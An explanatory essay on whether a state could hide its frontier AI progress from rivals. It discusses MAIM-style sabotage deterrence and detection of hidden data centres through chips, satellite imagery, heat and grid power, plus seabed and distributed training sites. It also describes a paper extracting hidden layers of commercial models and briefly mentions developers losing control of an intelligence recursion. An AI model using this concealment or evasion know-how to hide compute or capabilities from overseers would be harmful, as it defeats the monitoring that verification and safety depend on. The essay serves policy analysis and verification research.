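# Can a state hide its AI progress, and how much secrecy would deter sabotage?

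## Why a state might hide how far its AI has come

In the debate over AI and national security, opacity means that other states cannot reliably tell how advanced a state's AI is, where the key work happens or what the AI can do. A state that leads in AI may fear that another will sabotage its projects before they succeed. Opacity might protect it, because a government that cannot find a project, or cannot judge how far the work has got, may hesitate to attack it. The developer is the state that builds the AI, and the rival is the state that decides whether to sabotage it. Sabotage is any deliberate act to delay or disable an AI project, from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to missile strikes on the data centres where the computation takes place.

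Most writers on the subject treat the United States as the developer and China as the rival, but the same reasoning applies to other pairs of states. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Delaney says that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

### What the rival is afraid of

Intelligence services routinely spy on foreign technology. The case for expecting them to also attack AI projects rests on the possibility of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every domain. The first state to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist.

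In the usual account of how a lead could grow that large, frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) takes over AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers and a small head start grows into a gap that others cannot close. They list missile defences, new drones and destructive cyberweapons among the possible results, but put more weight on how fast the leader could keep inventing. The developers might also lose control of a recursion, which would threaten the rival too.

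Katzke and Futerman (2024) narrow the claim in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if military capability jumps, because other states would keep pace with gradual gains or step in early. They add that the leader must also be able to undo its rivals' nuclear deterrent. This second condition looks hard to meet. Delaney points out that a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attack on the launchers would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), also doubts that advanced AI would make a disarming first strike reliable.

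Those doubts may not reassure the developer much. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, observes that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real state. A rival that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail has the same motive for a preventive attack (an attack made now to stop another state from becoming stronger later) as one that is right. It would also have to attack before the developer gains a decisive advantage, because an attack after that would achieve nothing. Katzke and Futerman add that the rival might expect a limited strike to bring only a limited war, and might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity.

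Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney sees a 60% chance that it would launch attacks that delay American work by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. For a developer worried about sabotage, the relevant figure is the 42% chance of the first two, since an attack does its damage whether or not the United States then backs down. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, with no track record of similar cases to check them against, but even half that risk would be worth some trouble to avoid.

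### Punishment and denial

To deter someone from an action is to make it less attractive to them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the standard division between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens further harm in response to the action, as when a government promises sanctions so that even a successful invasion would not be worth it. Deterrence by denial makes the action look likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that a would-be invader expects defeat.

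A rival wants to deter the developer from building superintelligence, and the developer wants to deter the rival from attacking. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the developer's options into three types. It can practise denial by hardening its facilities, concealing them or making them quick to recover. It can threaten retaliation. Or it can reassure the rival, through transparency or an offer to share technology, so that the rival prefers the status quo. Retaliation is a weak threat against cyberattacks, covert sabotage and assassinations, because the developer may never find out who was responsible. That pushes the developer towards denial, including concealment, but it cannot reassure the rival with facts it is concealing.

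A state can deter by denial without hiding anything. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI ecosystem more resilient and by preparing to counter other states' AI-enabled weapons. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the same broad range of tasks as a person.) The case for secrecy therefore depends on how it compares with other protections, as well as with no protection.

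### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known account of deterrence from the rival's side is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then at the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals will preventively sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, and that this should deter any state that understands the threat from trying.

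The rival's options form an escalation ladder. The mildest is espionage, which tells the rival what the developer is doing. Next come covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run, then overt cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The attacks on the AI project are a form of denial, because they aim to make it fail, while the broader hostilities are punishment. Escalating step by step gives the developer chances to back down, and MIRI notes that it also lets the rival find out whether milder methods work before trying harsher ones.

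The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself. But Hendrycks and Khoja explain that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a rival pre-emptively disrupts a project because it looks threatening, much as the United States has tried to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. The threat can work even if the developer does not know who carried out the sabotage.

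MAIM is a forecast that states will behave this way by default. It is also a recommendation that they make the stand-off safer by explaining their escalation ladders to each other, building data centres far from cities, accepting inspection and not hardening their projects against attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose a secret crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They write that its compound would be "easily observed by satellite" and think it implausible that any project could keep its information from a determined superpower. Hendrycks and Khoja add that today's projects are easy targets. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

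### Why the threat needs a visible target

A state cannot threaten to sabotage an AI project it does not know about. MAIM therefore works better the more each side knows about the other's projects, and a developer that wants to protect its own projects from sabotage benefits from hiding them.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI argue that a regime of threats is stable only within a narrow range of security. Security must be strong enough to stop terrorists and other non-state actors from stealing the models, but weak enough for governments to watch each other's projects and interfere with them. Stability depends on how well states can see and sabotage each other's progress, and on the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Detection and response together must take less time than breakout. Barnett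 and Scher would prefer an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI development over any such regime. They would also like early agreements against secrecy, perhaps including a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines. As a precedent for increasing visibility, they cite the Treaty on Open Skies, under which states flew reconnaissance missions over one another's territory.

Delaney argues that people who favour MAIM should not pursue Security Level 5, the highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND and meant to hold against the most capable states. People who would rather see the United States race ahead should, in Delaney's view, harden its data centres, invest in spreading training across several sites, and commit the country to severe retaliation. The two sets of policies would undermine each other if a government tried to follow both.

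MIRI's essay offers a way to see what secrecy breaks. It lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, given here with the rival as the state making the threat:

1. The developer cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. The rival can monitor that line.
3. The rival can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival credibly has the means to carry out its threat.
5. The rival credibly has the will to do so.
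6. The threatened cost outweighs what the developer stands to gain.
7. The developer responds to costs and benefits.

Secrecy directly reduces a rival's ability to monitor a state's AI progress. It also makes sabotage harder, since a missile or malicious code needs a target. Secrecy does not reduce the rival's will to sabotage, and may increase it.

MIRI considers monitoring the weakest part of MAIM, even when a developer hides nothing. The automation of AI research is gradual, so a developer can approach a recursion without taking any single step that would justify an attack. Companies cannot reliably predict what their own next model will do, and a model's abilities can grow after training ends. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the rival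 needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly concludes that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to react, and that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody knows exactly where that line is, and no rival has shown interest in testing it. The example is a reasonable answer to the demand for clearly communicated lines but a weak one on monitoring, because a government will notice if its power grid goes down but may not notice if a rival begins to automate research.

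It is also uncertain how well a rival's sabotage would work. MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that the essay describes, American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly. The essay calls this a limited sample. If sabotage only delays projects, a rival gains less from an attack than MAIM assumes, and a developer might need less secrecy to deter one.

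*Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses what would happen if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Milder steps on the escalation ladder would then be useless, and MAIM would depend on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Concealment could have the same effect if it defeated spies and hackers but did not hide the buildings.

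### Racing without a war

Katzke and Futerman ask under what conditions a state could race to superintelligence without a significant risk of war between great powers. They find three:

- Its nuclear-armed rivals have not grasped what superintelligence would mean. This undercuts the reason for racing, which was that those rivals were racing too.
- It can mislead its rivals about how far its work has come. They judge this "likely impossible given the scale required".
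- Its rivals think their own chances of winning are good enough that an attack is not worth the risk. This requires a dangerously close race, with almost every resource going into speed and no margin left for safety.

Katzke and Futerman argue that secrecy is "likely impossible" because a rival can watch a project of this size through its energy use, conspicuous infrastructure, international supply chains and effect on what well-known researchers are doing. People can also be bribed, blackmailed or persuaded, and even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman do not measure any of these signals, and they wrote in December 2024, so their conclusion is best read as a considered guess. They also set a high bar, counting secrecy as a success only if China fails to realise that the United States is close to superintelligence. They do not consider what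 happens if China suspects this but cannot tell whether completion is two months or two years away, or which buildings matter.

They do identify a dilemma that applies to any degree of secrecy. A rival that can spy on the project can steal the results and keep pace, which shrinks the developer's lead, but a rival that cannot spy may attack. With the window that Barnett and Scher describe, the developer accepts a smaller lead to avoid an attack. A developer that chooses secrecy to protect its lead is betting that it can do so without being attacked.

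### Five facts a developer could hide

Whether that bet is reasonable depends on what the developer hides. A rival planning sabotage would want to know five things, and the developer may be able to hide only some of them.

| Fact | What the rival needs it for | Under partial uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That the project exists | To have a reason to act at all | The rival knows |
| Its scale | To judge how serious the effort is and how much an attack would have to destroy | The rival knows roughly |
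| Its progress | To decide when to act, and whether there is still time | The rival does not know |
| Its weak points | To choose a target and a method that would work | The rival does not know |
| The response an attack would bring | To estimate what the attack would cost | The rival does not know |

The last column describes partial uncertainty, the more modest of two forms of opacity. The more ambitious form is near-complete secrecy, in which the rival has no usable knowledge of the project's existence, scale or progress. Katzke and Futerman's scepticism applies most strongly to near-complete secrecy, since energy use, construction and supply chains reveal existence and scale first. It applies less to hiding weak points, which can stay secret even when the building has been widely photographed. Satellites also cannot record how the developer would respond to an attack, because that depends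 on its future decisions.

Whether opacity protects a developer therefore depends on how much of this it can hide from a capable intelligence service, and how much it needs to hide before sabotage stops being worth the risk. If near-complete secrecy fails, the proposal can still work, but probably only if partial uncertainty is enough to deter sabotage. More doubt may not always mean more safety, since a long period of ambiguity about states' capabilities gives them many chances to miscalculate. Sarah Kreps, in Kreps and colleagues, regards such a period as the main danger on the way to advanced AI for this reason.

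## Whether data centres, chips and power can be hidden

A frontier AI project needs large numbers of specialised chips, buildings to house them, electricity, cooling and people, all of which leave traces. Most research on detecting such projects is about whether a state could cheat on an agreement to limit AI. Inspectors under such an agreement might be able to enter buildings and read electricity meters, but a rival planning sabotage has only satellites, spies and public records, so it will usually see less than this research suggests.

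*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the most systematic account. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work.) For each of the main ways of finding a hidden data centre, it estimates the size below which the method stops working. Size is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

### Chips

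The supply chain for the best AI chips depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. These firms know what they sold and to whom, and their governments can ask for the records. Everyone else has to estimate sales from company accounts and analysts' reports.

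The research organisation Epoch AI publishes such an estimate for the whole world, *AI Chip Owners*. Using its figures, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips and match 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of the rest, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. They expect that further work could trace much of this remainder. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

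Koopmanschap and Barten write "chips", but the figures appear to be H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses for its totals. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the January figure in that unit. Because newer chips are more powerful, a state may have fewer to hide than the figures suggest. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a hidden stock of a million H100-equivalents could be as few as 435,000 physical chips.

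The ceiling is also less useful against an American project than a Chinese one. Epoch AI records who owns chips, not where they are or what they are used for, and most belong to a handful of American companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A secret American project could use chips already counted under one of those names. For China, the problem is that the count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data from September 2026 consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia, or roughly 100,000 chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. Smuggling evidently leaves traces, but they appear late and do not show where the chips went. China could not easily replace foreign chips with its own, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

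### Buildings, cooling and heat

A small research group can find and measure large data centres from public sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes learning of a site from the news, company announcements or permits, and then looking for it in satellite images. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Sharper commercial images show the outdoor cooling units, row of backup generators and nearby electrical substation that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. In the United States, diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, and the application often gives their number and capacity.

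The researchers once read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

Epoch AI then estimates how much power a site uses from its cooling equipment, partly by counting and measuring the fans. Where another figure was available for comparison, Epoch's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. A foreign intelligence service, with better satellites and more staff, should do at least as well. That is accurate enough for the rival to work out roughly how large a project is.

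Coverage is much less complete. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its catalogue included 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten had used a figure of 15% in July. Epoch AI has concentrated on large, recent and mostly American sites, so the rest is not necessarily hidden. But it says that it can easily miss sites below 100 MW, and that one standard Amazon design houses tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

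Many countries do not put building permits online, and in China a data centre's substation is often in its own building. Outsiders have still studied Chinese sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

Heat shows whether a data centre is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data centre that looked finished, with its cooling units in place on the roof. Thermal images showed that the building was uniformly cold, so it was not yet running. Drones need access to the airspace, which a rival will not usually have. Large sites also give off enough heat to have a distinctive signature in satellite and aerial images, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial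 Superintelligence* (2025).

### Electricity

According to the same draft agreement, a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. The transmission lines for such a load are visible from space, and the draft calls it unlikely that any large data centre today gets its power through buried lines.

Grid records are more precise than images, but someone has to provide them. A data centre's load is high and nearly constant, whereas most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. A utility will notice a customer drawing 10 MW but may not know that the customer is training AI. The records also omit any electricity that a site generates itself, although gas turbines are visible in images and, in the United States,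 need permits.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) shows how much a government could learn about its own territory if it used this information fully. Sixteen H100s with their servers and cooling draw about 26 kW, as much as twenty American households. Utilities already find loads of that size. In British Columbia, cannabis farms were stealing about 850 GWh a year, and Parshall estimates that each drew 20 to 40 kW. The utility compared the power it sent down each line with the total on its customers' meters, looked for the source of the difference, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. A foreign rival could do this only by breaking into the utility's systems or recruiting an employee.

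### How much size matters

Koopmanschap and Barten rate three physical methods at four sizes, first on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| Method | Access needed | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | None | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aerial images | Airspace | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
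| Electricity records | Help from the utility | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |

If the operator tries to hide the site, they rate all three methods as partly working at 100,000 and failing at the smaller sizes. Documents and human sources are also less useful at small sites, because these employ fewer people and attract less attention.

Cooling explains most of the drop. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers, yet the computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a tower beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and needs only ordinary air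 conditioning.

The evidence for the threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents is thin. It comes from one open-source project, Joshua Clymer's automatic image classifier, which identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and add that intelligence agencies may have methods that do not appear in open research. They are even less sure about deliberate concealment. They think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

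### An example: 100,000 H100s

A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 MW, not counting cooling, if its servers run at their full rating, which Parshall gives as 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, or about 1.28 kW per chip. That would supply about 108,000 American homes, based on Parshall's figure for household use. Other estimates differ because they count different things. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, which scales up to 120 MW for 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kW per chip, which gives 100 MW. Parshall's estimate with cooling is 1.6 kW per chip, or 160 MW, even though it assumes that servers run somewhat below their rating.

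The local utility would notice a load that large. Parshall finds only about fifty industrial sites in the United States that average 150 MW or more, all in heavily documented industries such as oil refining, steel and chemicals. Data centres of this size are more common, and outsiders know several of them well. Stargate Abilene, a complex in Texas built for OpenAI, uses about 147 MW per building, a figure Epoch AI chose after comparing six sources that ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site with about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of computing equipment. The example site would look like a single building at Abilene, or half of Omaha.

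Chip accounting is a much weaker check than satellite imagery. If a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for, they could fill ten such sites. A rival that relied on sales records alone could not rule out even a very large secret project. A rival with good satellite images would have a fair chance of finding the building, unless the developer had taken great trouble to disguise it.

A site could be much smaller and still matter. On Parshall's assumptions about how efficiently the chips run, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^27 operations in about five months, and 10,000 would perform 10^26 in the same time. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that California's law on frontier AI applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. So a site at the edge of what satellites can reliably find could train a model that California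 counts as frontier. It could not support a whole frontier project, which also needs computing power for experiments and for running the finished models.

The power needed for a given amount of computing is also falling. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 Google Omaha will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW. At that ratio, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 44 MW for computing equipment. Each year, a site can therefore hold more computing power before its power use and heat reveal it, so the table above will date quickly. But frontier projects are growing too, so a developer that wants to stay ahead must keep adding computing power.

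### Data centres on the seabed

A developer might put a data centre underwater if buildings on land are too visible. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines this option. An underwater data centre consists of sealed capsules on the seabed, cooled by the surrounding water and connected to the shore by a cable. Microsoft ran a capsule of 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 and later dropped the project. A Chinese company, Highlander, operates commercial capsules off Hainan.

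Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. They estimate that this would take 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 capsules, each more powerful than any that outsiders have verified on the seabed. Existing submarine cables carry far more power than that, and cooling is easier than on land. Repairs are the hard part. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, there would be one about every half-hour with 100,000. Many repairs involve unplugging a connector or cleaning a fibre by hand, which today's operators can do only by lifting the whole capsule out of the water. A state could instead install many spare parts and connections, at great cost and with long delays.

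Once the capsules were running, a rival would have trouble finding them. Their heat would usually disperse before it measurably warmed the surface, except in shallow, calm water. Their transformers would hum at 100 or 120 Hz, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum. An ordinary listening buoy would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to pick it up, which would usually put the buoy inside the developer's territorial waters.

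Construction is much easier to see. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay power cables of the required size. Most carry transponders that report their position, and radar satellites can pick out ships that have switched theirs off. Few shipyards can build large pressure hulls, and those that can are well known. Frequent repairs would also keep bringing ships back to the same spot.

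Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is a less likely hiding place than an underground site or an ordinary industrial building, both of which would be easier to build discreetly and to maintain. Their numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates, but the conclusion does not depend on precise values. They mention only in passing that a seabed site would also be easier to sabotage if a rival found it. The explosions that damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022 showed that an attacker can destroy large undersea installations and that it is hard to establish who did it.

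### Workers and suppliers

Every large site involves people outside the secret project. At Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $30 billion per gigawatt, a 130 MW site costs about $4 billion, which goes to builders, electricians, equipment makers and a power company. Any of them may talk, and their invoices and deliveries are evidence of the site even if nobody does.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses three ways to learn from people: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. A rival can count only on the last, since the other two normally need the developer's consent. The paper describes the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Whistleblower programmes, for instance, depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Epoch AI can put a percentage on its satellite estimates,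 but nobody can do that for these methods. Still, one well-placed employee can reveal things that no image shows, including which building matters and what the models can do.

### Training spread over many sites

All of these detection methods work best on one large site. Conventional training favours such sites because the chips exchange updates at every step and need very fast connections. In newer training methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites combine their results at intervals over slower links. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split across twenty data centres of 5,000 each. Each data centre would draw about 6 MW, which would make it too small for satellites to find reliably.

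It is uncertain how well developers could hide large training runs. Rahman's simulations suggest that they could spread the runs over many small sites, but that the cost would rise steeply with scale, and that chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections would restore much of the lost ability to detect them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports doubt about whether training spread out in this way can keep up with the frontier, but warns that if it does, frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade.

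Spreading the work does not reduce the number of chips, and if anything it increases it. This is one reason why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings. It also gives a searcher more chances, because finding one site is enough to expose the whole project. Parshall works this out for a government searching its own country. A run of 10^26 operations on the smallest sites, with 16 chips each, would need about 130 of them, somewhere among about 235,000 American premises large enough to contain one unnoticed. A single random inspection has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding a site. The chance that *n* inspections find at least one is

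1 − (1 − 130/235,000)^*n*

which reaches 95% at about 5,400 inspections, or 2,700 a year over two years. The American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 a year. Parshall assumes here that an inspector who visits the right building always recognises what is in it, which is optimistic. If some of the small sites are inside much larger premises, the number rises to about 6,700 a year.

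None of this helps a foreign rival, which cannot send inspectors into thousands of American factories. Spreading out training therefore protects a developer far more against another state than against its own authorities. The rival would probably still know from chip purchases and the people involved that the project existed, but it would be less sure how large the project was and where to strike.

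### Whether AI makes hiding harder

AI also helps those searching for hidden sites. Epoch AI's staff use it to search permit databases and find documents that give a site's exact address. Clymer's classifier classifies satellite images automatically, so an analyst could apply it to a whole country, including buildings that nobody previously had time to check.

But the classifier failed on small data centres, and a container-sized site with ordinary air conditioning has no distinctive features to recognise in an image. AI may help more by combining weak clues, such as a modest power load, an unusual delivery and an engineer who has changed jobs. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether new or combined methods could find smaller sites. For now, AI seems to make large sites harder to hide, but nobody seems to have shown that it does the same for small ones.

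### What a visible building is used for

A developer may not need to hide its buildings, because a data centre that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one that is answering customers' questions (inference). Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a site. For example, it lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google Omaha but marks this as speculative. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* estimates how much computing power the largest developers devote to research, training and inference, but only for whole companies, not for particular buildings. Rented computing power adds to the uncertainty, because nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese customers use, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*.

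Someone with an electricity meter in the right place could tell whether a data centre is being used for training or inference. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, as *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes, whereas the power used for inference rises and falls with daily and weekly demand from customers. Power use during training also goes up and down about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results.

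*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm in 1% of cases. Against the most effective disguise tested, it caught at least 87% of runs over a full day. These results come from simulated data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could also set off the detector. The detector also needs a meter on the site's power supply. States might agree to install one, but a hostile rival would have to place it secretly.

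Even a perfect detector of training would miss part of what a rival fears, because a data centre running thousands of AI researchers during an intelligence recursion is performing inference, just as it does for customers. AI researchers can work through the night, when customer demand would probably fall, so a site whose load stays flat overnight with no sign of training might be worth a closer look.

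## Whether capabilities and research methods can be hidden

A rival that has found the data centres and counted the chips knows roughly how large the developer's effort is, but not what the chips have produced. To learn that, it has to study the products the developer sells, read its papers, recruit or listen to its employees, hack its computers, or wait for a result that only an unreleased model could achieve. Most public evidence about these channels comes from American companies guarding commercial secrets. These companies lack most of the powers a government could use to stop leaks, so their record shows what leaks under ordinary precautions.

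### Computing power as a guide to progress

Outsiders have long judged AI models partly by how much computation went into training them. Some of the inputs, such as spending, are easy to follow. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. It is much less clear what the company got for that money.

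In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and his fellow founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on the same day that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This was far less than outsiders had assumed, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

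Comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, indicate roughly how large the error was. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had estimated that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he halved the hardware estimate to 25,000. If these models are among those below 10^26, his estimate of operations was at least three times too high. An intelligence service might have done better, but it would have started from much of the same public information.

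A rival that made this mistake would have thought Anthropic's training methods less efficient than they were, and so underestimated what the company could do with the rest of its chips. It might also have looked for the wrong kind of building. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could have trained most of the year's Claude models in at most five months each. Another commenter under the same post concludes that covert projects are easier than assumed in one proposal for an international pause.

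That conclusion may not hold for the best models. Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more, and guesses that its next large model will need about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. The same 10,000 chips would take more than six years to perform that many. A hidden site of this size could stay closer to the frontier than outsiders had thought, but it probably could not lead.

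Anthropic kept the figure secret for most of a year, and it came out only because the company chose to publish it. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing it would help competitors but thought the public debate needed it. By the next day, Chinese readers could find it in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网).

### What a product gives away

A rival that can buy access to a model can run it on standard benchmarks, measure its speed and price, and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Sometimes the rival can also learn about the model's internal design. TweakTown's *Researchers break into OpenAI's and Google's AI models revealing hidden secrets* describes a 2024 paper in which thirteen computer scientists did this with models from OpenAI and Google.

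The method uses the last step of a language model's calculation, which multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but *h* is only a few thousand, so the lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. A researcher can therefore find *h*, the model's width, by collecting somewhat more than *h* lists of scores and calculating how many are independent. For two of OpenAI's smaller models, the researchers recovered the whole final matrix for less than $20. Both companies then changed their products to make the attack harder. The attack revealed one layer of models already on sale, but not how the companies had trained them.

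A product also shows only the minimum its developer can do, because the developer may have something better that it has not released. A rival most needs to know how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research, since that would be the sign of an intelligence recursion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show this.

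Outsiders still try to estimate how much engineering work has sped up at the leading AI companies. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in 2026, puts the figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times some months later. The author had planned to predict the future, but found that so much of the present was also guesswork that it needed its own essay. Though well informed, the author revised the estimates after a single announcement, that of Anthropic's new model Mythos.

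Anthropic has since begun to publish some of the missing evidence. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power among uses. Anthropic wants the public to be able to follow the pace of development. If it kept publishing the first measure, a foreign government could track how close a recursion was almost as easily as the public could.

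### The surprise of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of outsiders misjudging a country's progress is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem at length before it answers. It performed almost as well as OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model, and cost far less to use. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called the model impressive, particularly for its price.

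DeepSeek had hidden very little, so the surprise among officials and developers does not show that a state can hide a great deal. The company put a preview of R1 online in November 2024. In December it published a detailed report on DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, in which it stated that the final training run had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and cost about $5.6 million. Specialists had read these reports, but most of the people who were surprised in January had not been paying attention.

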